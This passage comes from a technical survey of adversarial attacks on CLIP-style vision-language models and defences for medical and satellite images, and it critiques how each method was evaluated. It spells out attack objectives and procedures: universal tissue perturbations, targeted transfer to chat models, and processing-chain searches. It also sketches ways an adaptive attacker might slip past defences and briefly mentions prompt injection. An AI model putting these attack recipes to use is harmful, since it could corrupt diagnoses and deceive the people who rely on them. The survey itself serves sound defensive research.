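R-TPT (Sheng et al., 2025) changes the prompt instead of the image. It makes several altered copies of the image and tunes the prompt so that CLIP's prediction for each copy becomes more confident. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to the copies it rates as reliable.

In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) present MAC, which makes slightly rotated, shifted, resized, blurred or recoloured views of an image, counterattacks each one and averages the resulting similarity scores. MAC transforms each view once more and makes the counterattack stronger the further the embedding moves, whereas TTC uses an on-off rule. The embedding's movement under MAC rose steadily with attack strength on all 20 of their datasets, while TTC's measure went up and down.

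Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, start from the observation that attacks mostly use fine detail. On ImageNet, about 90% of the energy in the attack's gradient lies in the middle and high spatial frequencies, which blurring removes. Blurring therefore changes an attacked image's embedding much more than a clean one's. Their method, CSR, compares the embeddings of the image x and a blurred copy x_low. If their cosine is at least 0.85, it classifies the image unchanged. Otherwise it takes three steps to find a perturbation δ, of at most 4/255, that maximises

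cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x_low)) − cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x)).

The first term pulls the embedding toward a target, and the second pushes it away from its starting point, as TTC does. Averaged over six datasets of general objects, accuracy under attack was 51.6% with the pull alone, 44.7% with the push alone and 69.8% with both.

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model so that a hidden trigger produces a chosen output. Its method, BaP, edits one layer so that the internal change typical of adversarial images acts as the trigger and produces a strong signal in a direction taken from an arbitrary phrase, such as "a white teapot". If the signal crosses a threshold, BaP takes two steps away from the current embedding, as TTC would, and then one step towards the activity typical of clean images. BaP changes some weights, but in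 a single calculation that takes a few milliseconds.

Both the typical attack and the typical clean activity come from ImageNet photographs. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean ImageNet photographs would exceed it, but that share may differ for X-rays or leaves.

These methods are fast enough for routine use. On one graphics card, undefended CLIP takes 3.4 milliseconds per image. CSR takes 4.2 milliseconds on a clean image and 26 on an attacked one, BaP takes 3.8 and 57 respectively, and R-TPT takes about 176 on both.

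### Scores on satellite tiles and tissue

The next table covers two larger versions of CLIP under ten-step PGD at 1/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Model | Defence | 14 ordinary sets | EuroSAT | PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 66.2% / 0.6% | 42.9% / 0.0% | 48.4% / 7.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | TTC | 56.1% / 25.6% | 45.6% / 10.2% | 48.2% / 23.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | R-TPT | 66.4% / 54.1% | 29.6% / 22.3% | 54.6% / 39.2% |
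| ViT-B/16 | CSR | 65.4% / 59.9% | 42.9% / 40.4% | 48.5% / 50.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | BaP | 63.3% / 53.0% | 42.2% / 42.0% | 48.6% / 52.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 72.3% / 1.9% | 54.8% / 0.1% | 49.6% / 0.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | TTC | 64.3% / 31.1% | 52.1% / 7.7% | 50.1% / 16.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | R-TPT | 72.9% / 63.0% | 38.8% / 33.6% | 43.6% / 50.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | CSR | 70.9% / 66.7% | 54.7% / 41.3% | 51.0% / 59.2% |

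The BaP figures come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Nie and colleagues. The two papers share four authors and report identical scores for TTC and R-TPT on these models, so they don't confirm each other. *Backdoor as Probe* omits CSR from its comparison, although CSR has a higher average on the same 16 datasets (58.1% versus 52.3% for BaP on ViT-B/16).

On satellite tiles, R-TPT, CSR and BaP all keep accuracy clearly above chance under this attack, but TTC does not. R-TPT lowers clean accuracy on the tiles by 13 points with ViT-B/16 and 16 with ViT-L/14, though it doesn't lower it on the ordinary sets. CSR loses almost no clean accuracy on the tiles or the ordinary sets.

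BaP outperforms R-TPT under attack on ViT-B/16 but not on the larger ViT-L/14. Averaged over aircraft, textures, EuroSAT and PCAM, BaP scores 38.0% and R-TPT 28.6% on ViT-B/16. On ViT-L/14, BaP scores 35.5% and R-TPT 37.3%.

Kim and Um tested MAC separately, on ViT-L/14 with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. MAC scored 25.6% on EuroSAT, well above chance and ahead of R-TPT (20.4%) and TTC (0.1%). But it kept only 54% of its clean accuracy there, compared with an average of 95% on the seven other datasets in that test. None of their 20 datasets is medical.

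*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that needs no gradient steps. It averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies of the image, then moves the image's original embedding towards and past that average. The amount of noise depends on how the image responds to weak and strong noise. On ViT-B/32 under ten-step PGD, the method averages 58.5% accuracy at 1/255 and 61.0% at 4/255 over 12 datasets, including the satellite dataset EuroSAT. The tests with 100-step PGD, AutoAttack and another strong attack leave out EuroSAT, and the paper doesn't test the medical dataset PCAM, so its evidence under those stronger attacks covers neither satellite nor medical images.

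### Why accuracy can rise under attack

Some PCAM scores are higher under attack than on clean images. On ViT-L/14, R-TPT rises from 43.6% to 50.4%, which is only chance level, and CSR rises from 51.0% to 59.2%. It is odd that CSR scores above chance on attacked patches when the model can't find tumours in clean ones.

The likely explanation is that the attack reveals the true label, since a standard attack uses that label to move the image away from the correct class. Suppose there are two classes and CLIP classifies 500 of 1,000 patches correctly. The attack makes those 500 wrong and pushes the other 500 further towards the wrong class, so all 1,000 are now wrong. A defence that detected every attack and swapped the predicted class would then score 100%, even if it could not recognise tumours.

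Nie and colleagues noticed the effect under strong attacks and suggest that adversarial images carry information about the decision boundary, which CSR can use. This is true in these tests but would help little in practice, because an attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis has no reason to alter a scan that the model already gets wrong.

Malik and colleagues call this label leakage and avoid it by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. Under their rule, the answer-swapping defence would score 50% on the same patches.

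Label leakage also affects tasks with more classes, though less predictably. Under attack, CSR's accuracy on aircraft rises from 22.7% to 31.2% with ViT-B/16, and MAC's rises from 28.0% to 31.3% with ViT-L/14. The EuroSAT scores could be inflated too. BaP's accuracy is 42.2% on clean tiles and 42.0% under attack, but some of the correct answers under attack may be for tiles that the model originally got wrong. Measuring the true robust accuracy would require counting only the tiles that the model classified correctly both before and after the attack.

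### Attackers who know about the defence

In TTC's main tests, the attacker has CLIP's weights but doesn't know that anyone will counterattack. Malik and colleagues make the same assumption and call it realistic, because an attacker can download the model but may not know what the user has added to it. That might well be true of a farmer submitting a leaf photograph, but the code for several of these defences is public, and an organised fraudster could try the few likely ones.

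TTC fails against strong attacks even when the attacker doesn't account for it. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, Nie and colleagues measured 2.7% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 4/255 and 0.3% under AutoAttack. TTC's average accuracy under AutoAttack across aircraft, textures, EuroSAT and PCAM was also 0.3%, so its accuracy on EuroSAT or PCAM alone was at most about 1.4%.

The newer methods did better on those four datasets under AutoAttack at 4/255. CSR averaged 32.6% accuracy, R-TPT 23.2% and BaP 13.8%. Giving the same answer for every image in a dataset would average about 16%, so BaP's result shows no useful robustness at this budget. These two papers use "AutoAttack" to mean only one of its component algorithms, and they omit the gradient-free search that can expose defences with misleading gradients.

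Other details suggest that the attacks in the CSR comparison were fairly weak. Undefended ViT-B/32 scored 24.8% on PCAM under ten-step PGD at 1/255, whereas Xing, Zhao and Sebe measured 0.1% with the same model, budget and step count. A much stronger attack, AutoAttack at 4/255, also had little effect on the fine-tuned models. On the four sets above, FARE's average fell only from 28.0% to 27.6%, and TeCoA's rose from 25.1% to 25.5%. An attack computed on TeCoA's own weights should not raise its accuracy. Most likely Nie and colleagues computed the adversarial images on the original CLIP and reused them, which would make this a transfer attack on the fine-tuned models.

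The ReACT-CLIP comparison may also overstate robustness. MAC averages 23.7% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255 but 33.3% at 4/255. A larger budget can't make a defence more robust, so MAC's true robust accuracy at 4/255 can't be higher than 23.7%. ReACT-CLIP's own average hardly changes between 1/255 and 16/255, probably more because the attack is weak than because the defence is strong.

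An adaptive attack would be a better test. Xing, Zhao and Sebe acknowledge that such attacks have got around test-time defences for conventional classifiers. They outline one that they say may break TTC, but they report no scores for it.

The evidence for the 2026 methods varies:

- **CSR:** Nie and colleagues vary the attacker's goal but report no attack that takes CSR into account. An attacker could try to keep the blurred and original embeddings close together, so that CSR never intervenes.
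- **BaP:** Wang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack that also tries to avoid setting off the detector. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2% at 1/255. The attack doesn't account for the repair steps, so a more complete one might lower accuracy further. They did not run it on EuroSAT or PCAM.
- **MAC:** Kim and Um designed an attack that runs the full defence at every step, but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when computing gradients. This shortcut can point the attack in the wrong direction, so a good score against it would be only moderate evidence of robustness.
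- **ReACT-CLIP:** Malik and colleagues create the adversarial images before applying the defence, so their main results say nothing about an attacker who expects it.

None of these papers reports results for an adaptive attack on satellite or tissue images. The 40.4% and 42.0% on EuroSAT are therefore upper limits, and the true figures could be far lower. The evidence for Choi and colleagues' diffusion defence on EuroSAT is stronger because they tested it with an adaptive attack.

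### Which transformations preserve meaning

MAC only works if its transformations leave the correct answer unchanged. Kim and Um caution that their transformations may not suit every kind of image, and say that medical and remote-sensing images need different ones from natural images. Mirroring doesn't change the correct label for a photograph of a dog, but it puts the heart on the wrong side of a chest X-ray, which in a real patient would be a rare condition.

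| Images | Usually harmless | Could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Slight changes in brightness | Mirroring, or a crop that removes the edge of a lung |
| Stained tissue | Rotation and mirroring | Changes in colour, because the dyes distinguish cell nuclei from their surroundings, or blur that hides the texture of the nuclei |
| Satellite tiles | Rotation and mirroring | Changes in colour that make dry crops look like bare soil, or zooming that makes a stream look like a river |
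| Skin lesions | Rotation and mirroring | Changes in colour or size, which dermatologists use in diagnosis |
| Diseased leaves | Rotation and mirroring | Changes in colour that hide yellowing, or blur that removes small spots |

MAC's settings are mild. It rotates images by at most 5 degrees, shifts them by at most 4%, resizes them by at most 8% and changes colours only slightly, and it doesn't mirror them. These changes would seldom alter a diagnosis, though the blur could matter where a disease shows up as specks a few pixels wide.

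MAC depends most on its geometric changes. When Kim and Um removed the rotation, shifting and resizing, its average accuracy under attack on ten datasets fell from 45.2% to 6.0%. Removing the blur, the noise or the colour changes lowered it by less than three points in each case. This is encouraging for tissue and satellite images, because a defence could drop the risky colour changes and use much larger rotations. Quarter turns and mirroring give eight versions of a square image without changing any pixel's colour.

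A transformation also has to disrupt the attack, and those that preserve the information CLIP needs don't always do so. Xing, Zhao and Sebe tested an older defence that averages CLIP's predictions over mirrored and cropped copies of each image. On clean satellite tiles it scored 44.4%, slightly better than undefended CLIP, so the copies evidently kept that information. Under attack at 1/255, it scored 78.5% on STL-10's animals and vehicles but 6.9% on the tiles.

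CSR is also vulnerable to changes in colour. Nie and colleagues tested an attack that shifts the colours of the whole image instead of adding fine detail. Blurring doesn't remove the shift, so the blurred copy is as misleading as the original, and CSR's accuracy on everyday photographs fell to 3.7%. They did not repeat the test on stained tissue, where much of the diagnostic information is in the colour, which already varies between laboratories.

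## Attacks without model access and plausible changes in image quality

Most tests of CLIP on specialised images are white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's weights. An outsider may have only a similar public model to practise on, or control over how a scan is displayed and exported. Laboratory tests show that either can be enough to reduce accuracy sharply. One noise pattern, computed in 13 minutes on a single tissue model, cut another model's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5%. Deliberately misleading changes in shading, contrast and compression cut a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy from 85.5% to 33.5%. However, the attacks that transfer between models used much larger perturbation budgets than the usual white-box tests, and their targets were not zero-shot classifiers.

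### One noise pattern for several tissue models

Transfer attacks work because different models respond to some of the same features, as *When Background Matters* (2026), which attacks medical chat models, explains. Tissue models seem to have a lot in common. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed a single pattern δ that an attacker can add to any tissue image. They call it UTAP, for universal and transferable adversarial perturbation. It minimises

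(1/N) Σᵢ cos( f(xᵢ + δ), f(xᵢ) ), with every value of δ between −20/255 and 20/255.

Here f is the image encoder and the xᵢ are N training images. The loss pushes each attacked embedding away from the original one in any direction, and uses no labels or text. Training used 900 images and took 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using all 100,000 available images did not make the pattern more effective.

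The seven models in the main test are image encoders (UNI2-h, Prov-GigaPath, Virchow, Virchow2, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini) and do not classify by text. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings of clean images. The test set had 7,180 patches of colorectal tissue in nine classes, from patients who were not in the training set. A pattern computed on UNI2-h reduced that model's accuracy to 12.3%, about the level of random guessing. The same pattern reduced Virchow2's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.4% to 48.7%, although the attack used neither model's weights. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

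A perturbation made for one image is more effective on that image but nearly useless on others. The next table shows accuracy under three kinds of perturbation, compared with 97.4% on clean images.

| Perturbation | Images used to compute it | New images |
|---|---|---|
| One for each image | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| One for each tissue class | 1.4% | 29.8% (same class) |
| One for all images (UTAP) | 14.1% | 12.3% |

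Random masking and leaving out some of the encoder's attention calculations during training created a similar trade-off between models. The pattern became less harmful to UNI2-h but more harmful to the other models, because it depended less on features specific to UNI2-h.

The journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adds four tissue datasets and two convolutional networks, which process images differently from the seven transformers. On LC25000, a set of lung and colon images with five equally common classes, the pattern reduced one convolutional network's accuracy from 92.8% to 46.9% and the other's from 83.1% to 20.0%, which is chance level. On a dataset of several tumour types, the seven transformers lost 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points.

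UTAP's perturbation budget is 20 times the 1/255 used in the common white-box tests. Both versions of the paper describe the pattern as imperceptible, but the journal version also reports "clear visual perturbations" on the tumour images. A pathologist might notice something wrong in those images, but software that screens slides automatically would not.

The attacker doesn't need to see the images in advance, so tampered scanner software could add the same pattern to every slide. A fixed pattern should be fairly easy to detect, because averaging a few hundred attacked patches would cancel out most of the tissue detail and leave the pattern.

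The same loss would work on the image encoder of a zero-shot tissue model such as PLIP or CONCH, since it doesn't depend on how the model chooses a class. It is an open question whether a pattern computed on UNI2-h would also mislead those models. They were trained on images with captions, while UNI2-h was trained on images alone, so they may share fewer features with it.

### Medical chat models and a sample of 18

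Attackers can also use a public CLIP model to attack a commercial chat model. In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) used images of 18 confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. They computed perturbations for these images using OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), BiomedCLIP and BLIP (an image-text model that can write captions). They tested the altered images on four chat models, including Google's medical model MedGemma.

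The last column below is a rough 95% confidence interval, which treats the result as a share of 18 independent cases.

| Model | Transfer attacks that succeeded | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 25% to 66% |
| MedGemma | 37% | 19% to 60% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 17% | 6% to 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 1% to 26% |

No whole number of cases out of 18 gives 37%, so some cases must count more than once. If each image were attacked once from each of the three source models, there would be 54 attempts, which fits all four percentages. But repeated attempts on the same 18 images provide little evidence about other patients.

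The sample is large enough to show that transfer attacks sometimes work on these models and that GPT-5 was probably easier to mislead than Claude 4 Sonnet, but not to establish the rest of the ranking. Three cases per imaging type are too few to show whether skin photographs are more vulnerable than CT scans. Every patient had cancer, so the study didn't test attacks that make healthy tissue look malignant. The abstract gives no error rate for unaltered images, so a few of the successes may be cancers that the model would have missed anyway.

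White-box attacks on MedGemma succeeded more than 80% of the time, over twice as often as transfer attacks. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't prevent them. MedGemma was also the most resistant of the four models to prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in the text or the image. Prompt injection depends on the model following instructions, which a zero-shot classifier doesn't do.

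### Satellite images and targeted transfer

The closest evidence for satellite images also concerns chat models. *GeoThreat* tests a targeted attack, meant to make the model describe a particular wrong scene, such as a car park in place of houses. The attacker picks a target image of that scene and changes the original image until its embedding resembles the target's. The method matches the embedding of the whole image and the embeddings of the patches that matter most for the change. It does this on five public CLIP encoders at once, with a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps.

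The experimenters then asked six chat models to describe each of 500 altered images in one sentence. They counted an attack as successful when a language model rated the similarity between a chat model's descriptions of the altered image and the target image above 0.5. The table gives success rates for two pairs of source and target datasets.

| Chat model | UCM images, SIRI-WHU targets | SIRI-WHU images, UCM targets |
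|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| GeoChat (for satellite images) | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TEOChat (for satellite images) | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 70.6% |

The results for LLaVA are less surprising because it contains a CLIP image encoder much like the ones the attack used. GPT-5-mini is a better test of transfer to an unknown model, and the attack still succeeded on it at least half the time. An older method that used only the smallest of the five encoders succeeded on GPT-5-mini 11.0% and 6.6% of the time in the two tests. But the 0.5 threshold is lenient. GPT-5-mini's descriptions had an average similarity to the target of 0.50 in the first test and 0.61 in the second, so many of them may have matched the target only in part.

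The experiment also included a classification task, in which the chat models chose a scene category from a list. *GeoThreat* reports that the two satellite models were more vulnerable than the others on this task. In the captioning tests, the satellite models were harder to mislead than all three general open models. Training on satellite images therefore gave no consistent protection.

Unlike these targets, a zero-shot classifier has no language model between the embedding and the answer. If it used one of the five CLIP encoders, the same perturbation would be a white-box attack, and undefended CLIP already fails on satellite tiles at 1/255. Transfer from ordinary CLIP to RemoteCLIP has not been tested, but it would probably succeed often, since RemoteCLIP has the same kind of encoder and training loss.

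### Searching for a damaging chain of ordinary changes

An attacker may not need noise at all. Medical images pass through several processing steps before a model receives them, and each step has settings. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, search for settings that make a zero-shot classifier fail while the image still looks normal. They model three stages:

- **Acquisition:** smooth shading that makes some regions brighter than others, as uneven scanner sensitivity does.
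- **Display:** changes to the brightness window, contrast curve and number of grey levels.
- **Export:** shrinking and enlarging the image, then compressing it.

The search tries each stage alone and every combination in this order, seven in all. For each one, it looks for the settings that minimise

J = s(correct class) − s(wrong class),

where s is the cosine between the image's embedding and the average embedding of four prompts for that class. The model is wrong when J is negative. The search needs these scores and the true label, but not the weights. It tries settings at random or uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses new settings based on earlier results.

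A limit on structural similarity keeps the altered image close to the original. This measure compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and equals 1 for identical images. Chen and colleagues require at least 0.9 or 0.8, both over the whole image and over the body part alone. If an altered image x′ falls below the limit, they blend it with the original,

x_α = (1 − α)x + αx′,

using the largest α that satisfies the limit. They then keep whichever of the seven combinations gives the lowest J.

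The study tested attacks on four medical versions of CLIP using brain MRI, chest X-rays and abdominal CT, with 100 positive and 100 negative images of each type. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered images, then accuracy after Bayesian search at similarity limits of 0.9 and 0.8.

| Model | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 81.5% / 56.5% / 44.0% | 64.0% / 45.5% / 24.5% | 57.5% / 29.0% / 22.0% |
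| UniMed-CLIP | 65.0% / 48.0% / 44.0% | 58.5% / 48.5% / 42.5% | 54.0% / 15.5% / 8.5% |
| BMC-CLIP | 78.5% / 59.5% / 57.0% | 50.5% / 38.0% / 32.5% | 54.0% / 44.5% / 40.0% |
| Rad-CLIP | 93.0% / 71.5% / 50.5% | 85.5% / 33.5% / 28.0% | 50.0% / 44.0% / 30.0% |

Rad-CLIP's X-ray result is the most worrying, because the model was good at the task and the search still made it wrong two times out of three under the stricter limit. The CT results are much weaker evidence of lost diagnostic ability, because every model was close to the 50% chance level before the attack. UniMed-CLIP's fall to 8.5% on CT shows that its answers depend on the image, but probably on features such as brightness that have little to do with an injury.

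Structural similarity also can't show whether a radiologist would still see the finding. A small fracture could disappear without changing the average much.

Display changes alone did the most damage of the three stages, or tied for the most, with every model and image type. They reduced Rad-CLIP to 40.0% on X-rays, compared with 52.0% for export changes and 68.0% for shading. Chen and colleagues conclude that chains of changes do more damage than any single stage because the stages interact. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the full attack takes the best of seven combinations for each image, including the three single stages, and so should do at least as well as any of them even without interaction. Their success rates for separate combinations don't consistently favour the three-stage chain either.

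The search doesn't always find the attacker's best option. Shading alone raised BMC-CLIP's CT accuracy from 54.0% to 63.0%, although the attacker could have kept it at 54.0% by leaving the images unchanged. A better search would therefore probably lower some of the scores in the table.

This is a query attack, so it needs a system that returns its scores and allows many attempts on the same image. The main results don't cover attacks transferred from a public model.

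### Repairing the model and checking the image

Chen and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the original encoder fixed and adds one trainable matrix W. The encoder represents an image as a list of patch embeddings T, which the repair replaces with T + TWᵀ. Training uses only clean images. The training objective rewards correct answers, similar scores for two mildly altered views of the same image, and patch embeddings that relate to one another as they do in a second medical model.

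The repaired models were more accurate than the originals on the altered images, though usually still less accurate than the originals were on clean ones. In a few CT tests, the repaired model exceeded the original's clean accuracy, so part of the gain may come from learning the task better. But Chen and colleagues tested the repaired models on stored images that the search had made for the unrepaired models. This is only a transfer attack, and a new search on a repaired model could find settings that defeat it.

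They also asked chat models to judge whether an image was a plausible product of clinical equipment. OpenAI's and Google's general models did fairly well on clean images but often accepted the altered ones. Two medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma, scored 0% on altered images of all three types, the same score a model would get by accepting every image. Accepting these images may not be a mistake, since the attack is designed to produce plausible ones. A hospital could get firmer evidence of tampering by comparing the file with the scanner's original.

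### Benchmarks of fixed corruptions

Most studies of image quality apply a fixed list of changes to every image and don't search for the worst one. An early example for zero-shot tissue models is *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2024). PathCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on more than 200,000 tissue images and captions. On patches of lung tissue, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 52.4% under the mildest of four levels of blur and to 21.8% under the strongest.

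Normal tissue makes up 21.8% of these patches, so under strong blur PathCLIP probably classified almost every patch as normal and missed nearly every tumour, which is about the worst way for a cancer classifier to fail. Labelling every patch "tumour" would give 78.2% accuracy, and PathCLIP exceeded that under only two of the 28 altered conditions. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as relatively robust.

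*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduces a broader benchmark, MediMeta-C. It applies two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and changes in brightness, contrast and pixelation, each at five strengths, to five medical datasets. The table gives accuracy on clean images and average accuracy over all corruptions for four of the datasets. OCT is a scan of the layers of the retina.

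| Model | Blood cells | Mammograms | Retina photographs | OCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 17.8% / 18.4% | 41.1% / 42.2% | 78.3% / 78.8% | 24.3% / 24.9% |
| MedCLIP | 13.8% / 12.8% | 54.0% / 57.2% | 54.1% / 51.9% | 36.7% / 29.3% |
| BiomedCLIP | 8.6% / 8.3% | 46.9% / 48.6% | 20.9% / 21.0% | 20.7% / 22.1% |
| UniMed-CLIP | 11.6% / 14.7% | 39.6% / 39.6% | 78.9% / 78.7% | 24.7% / 25.0% |
| RobustMedCLIP | 80.1% / 42.7% | 60.7% / 60.6% | 79.4% / 71.6% | 67.7% / 48.2% |
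| Always naming the commonest class | About 20% | 60.4% | 79.1% | About 25% |

Imam and colleagues conclude that existing medical models degrade severely under corruption, but their accuracy figures don't show this for the first four models, whose accuracy was mostly low even on uncorrupted images. Some of these models look stable because they hardly use the image. UniMed-CLIP scores exactly 39.57% on mammograms under every corruption, as it would if it always gave the less common of the two answers, and BiomedCLIP behaves similarly on retina photographs.

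RobustMedCLIP is the version of BiomedCLIP that Imam and colleagues adapted to resist corruption. They adjusted about 1% of its parameters using 10% of the clean training images from each dataset (about 9,200 labelled scans for OCT), so it is not a zero-shot model on these tests. Its overall accuracy is much higher on blood cells and OCT, but on mammograms it classifies only one more image correctly than always choosing the most common class would.

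The benchmark's main measure, mean corruption error, doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses when images are corrupted. It divides a model's error on corrupted images by CLIP's error on the same images, so 100 means as many mistakes as CLIP. RobustMedCLIP scores 70 on blood cells, better than any other model, yet it loses nearly half its accuracy when those images are corrupted. It makes fewer mistakes than CLIP mainly because it learned the task, and it isn't clear that it learned to tolerate corruption.

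*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepBench, a tool in which a user describes how a type of image is made and GPT-4o chooses suitable corruptions from a list. GPT-4o chose artificial clouds for satellite images, for example, and never chose rain for medical ones. Koddenbrock and colleagues then compared CLIP with two similar models from Google, SigLIP and ALIGN.

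On uncorrupted satellite and aerial scenes, CLIP had an accuracy of 85%, SigLIP 76% and ALIGN 75%. When the scenes were corrupted, SigLIP and ALIGN made about 1.8 times as many errors as CLIP. On corrupted medical images, SigLIP made 3.4 times as many errors as CLIP and ALIGN made 2.6 times as many, but this was mostly because they were less accurate to begin with. The medical task is also much easier than diagnosis, since the model only has to name the kind of image, such as a dental X-ray or a breast ultrasound, and CLIP gets 97% right.

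DeepBench can also work without labels, by counting how often a corruption changes the model's prediction. Accuracy fell as this flip rate rose on both the medical and the satellite images, with correlations of −0.93 or stronger. This method would fail for a model like UniMed-CLIP on mammograms, because a model that always makes the same prediction has a flip rate of zero.

### Why tolerance of noise says little about attacks

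The corruption benchmark MediMeta-C and the attack CoDA use several of the same kinds of image change. They differ mainly in that MediMeta-C reports average accuracy across changes, while CoDA searches for changes that cause errors. MediMeta-C has 35 combinations of corruption and strength. A model that classifies an image correctly under 34 of them scores 97% on that image, but an attacker who can choose the combination can always cause an error by using the remaining one.

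The gap is much wider when the attacker can choose each pixel separately. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, with n equally weighted inputs, random noise typically moves the output only 1/√n as far as a chosen perturbation of the same size. For a full-size colour image, this ratio is 1/388, so random noise of 20 brightness steps moves the output about as far as a chosen perturbation of a twentieth of a step.

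The UTAP experiment on real networks found a similar contrast between random and chosen changes to images. A model that does well on noisy images may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack much smaller than the noise.

Limiting the attacker to realistic changes reduces the loss of accuracy but does not eliminate it. CoDA's display stage has seven adjustable numbers, compared with 150,528 for a pixel attack, and it still reduced Rad-CLIP's X-ray accuracy by more than half.

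A model protected against small perturbations may still fail on ordinary changes in image quality, since a new contrast setting can change many pixels by more than 4/255. A clinic would have to test the model against both kinds of change.

### Evidence from laboratories, not deployed systems

All of these results come from laboratory experiments. Even when the targets were commercial products, such as GPT-5 and Claude, the researchers sent the altered images themselves. None of the studies documents an attack on a classifier in use at a hospital, insurer, farm or satellite operator. Zheng and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks because they considered them "relatively uncommon in real-world scenarios", though they give no figures. Blur, pen marks and poor staining occur without an attacker, so they are the more immediate concern for most laboratories.

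The UTAP preprint argues that even proprietary diagnostic systems approved by regulators could be vulnerable, but its experiments use models that anyone can download. The experiments also test classification of small patches one at a time, whereas a diagnostic system often combines thousands of patches from a slide. Wang, Yang and colleagues expect the attack to damage slide-level results too, because these depend on the same embeddings. That is plausible if the pattern is on every patch, but an attacker who could alter only a few patches might not change the result.

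A perturbation also has to survive the system's preprocessing. Resizing or compression can weaken faint noise, and a pattern computed for patches of 224 by 224 pixels may not line up if the software crops the slide differently. Preprocessing is less likely to disrupt CoDA's changes, because they consist of the same operations that the software performs.

None of these experiments includes crop images. DeepBench's handheld photographs of plated food are the closest match to a farmer's photograph of a leaf.
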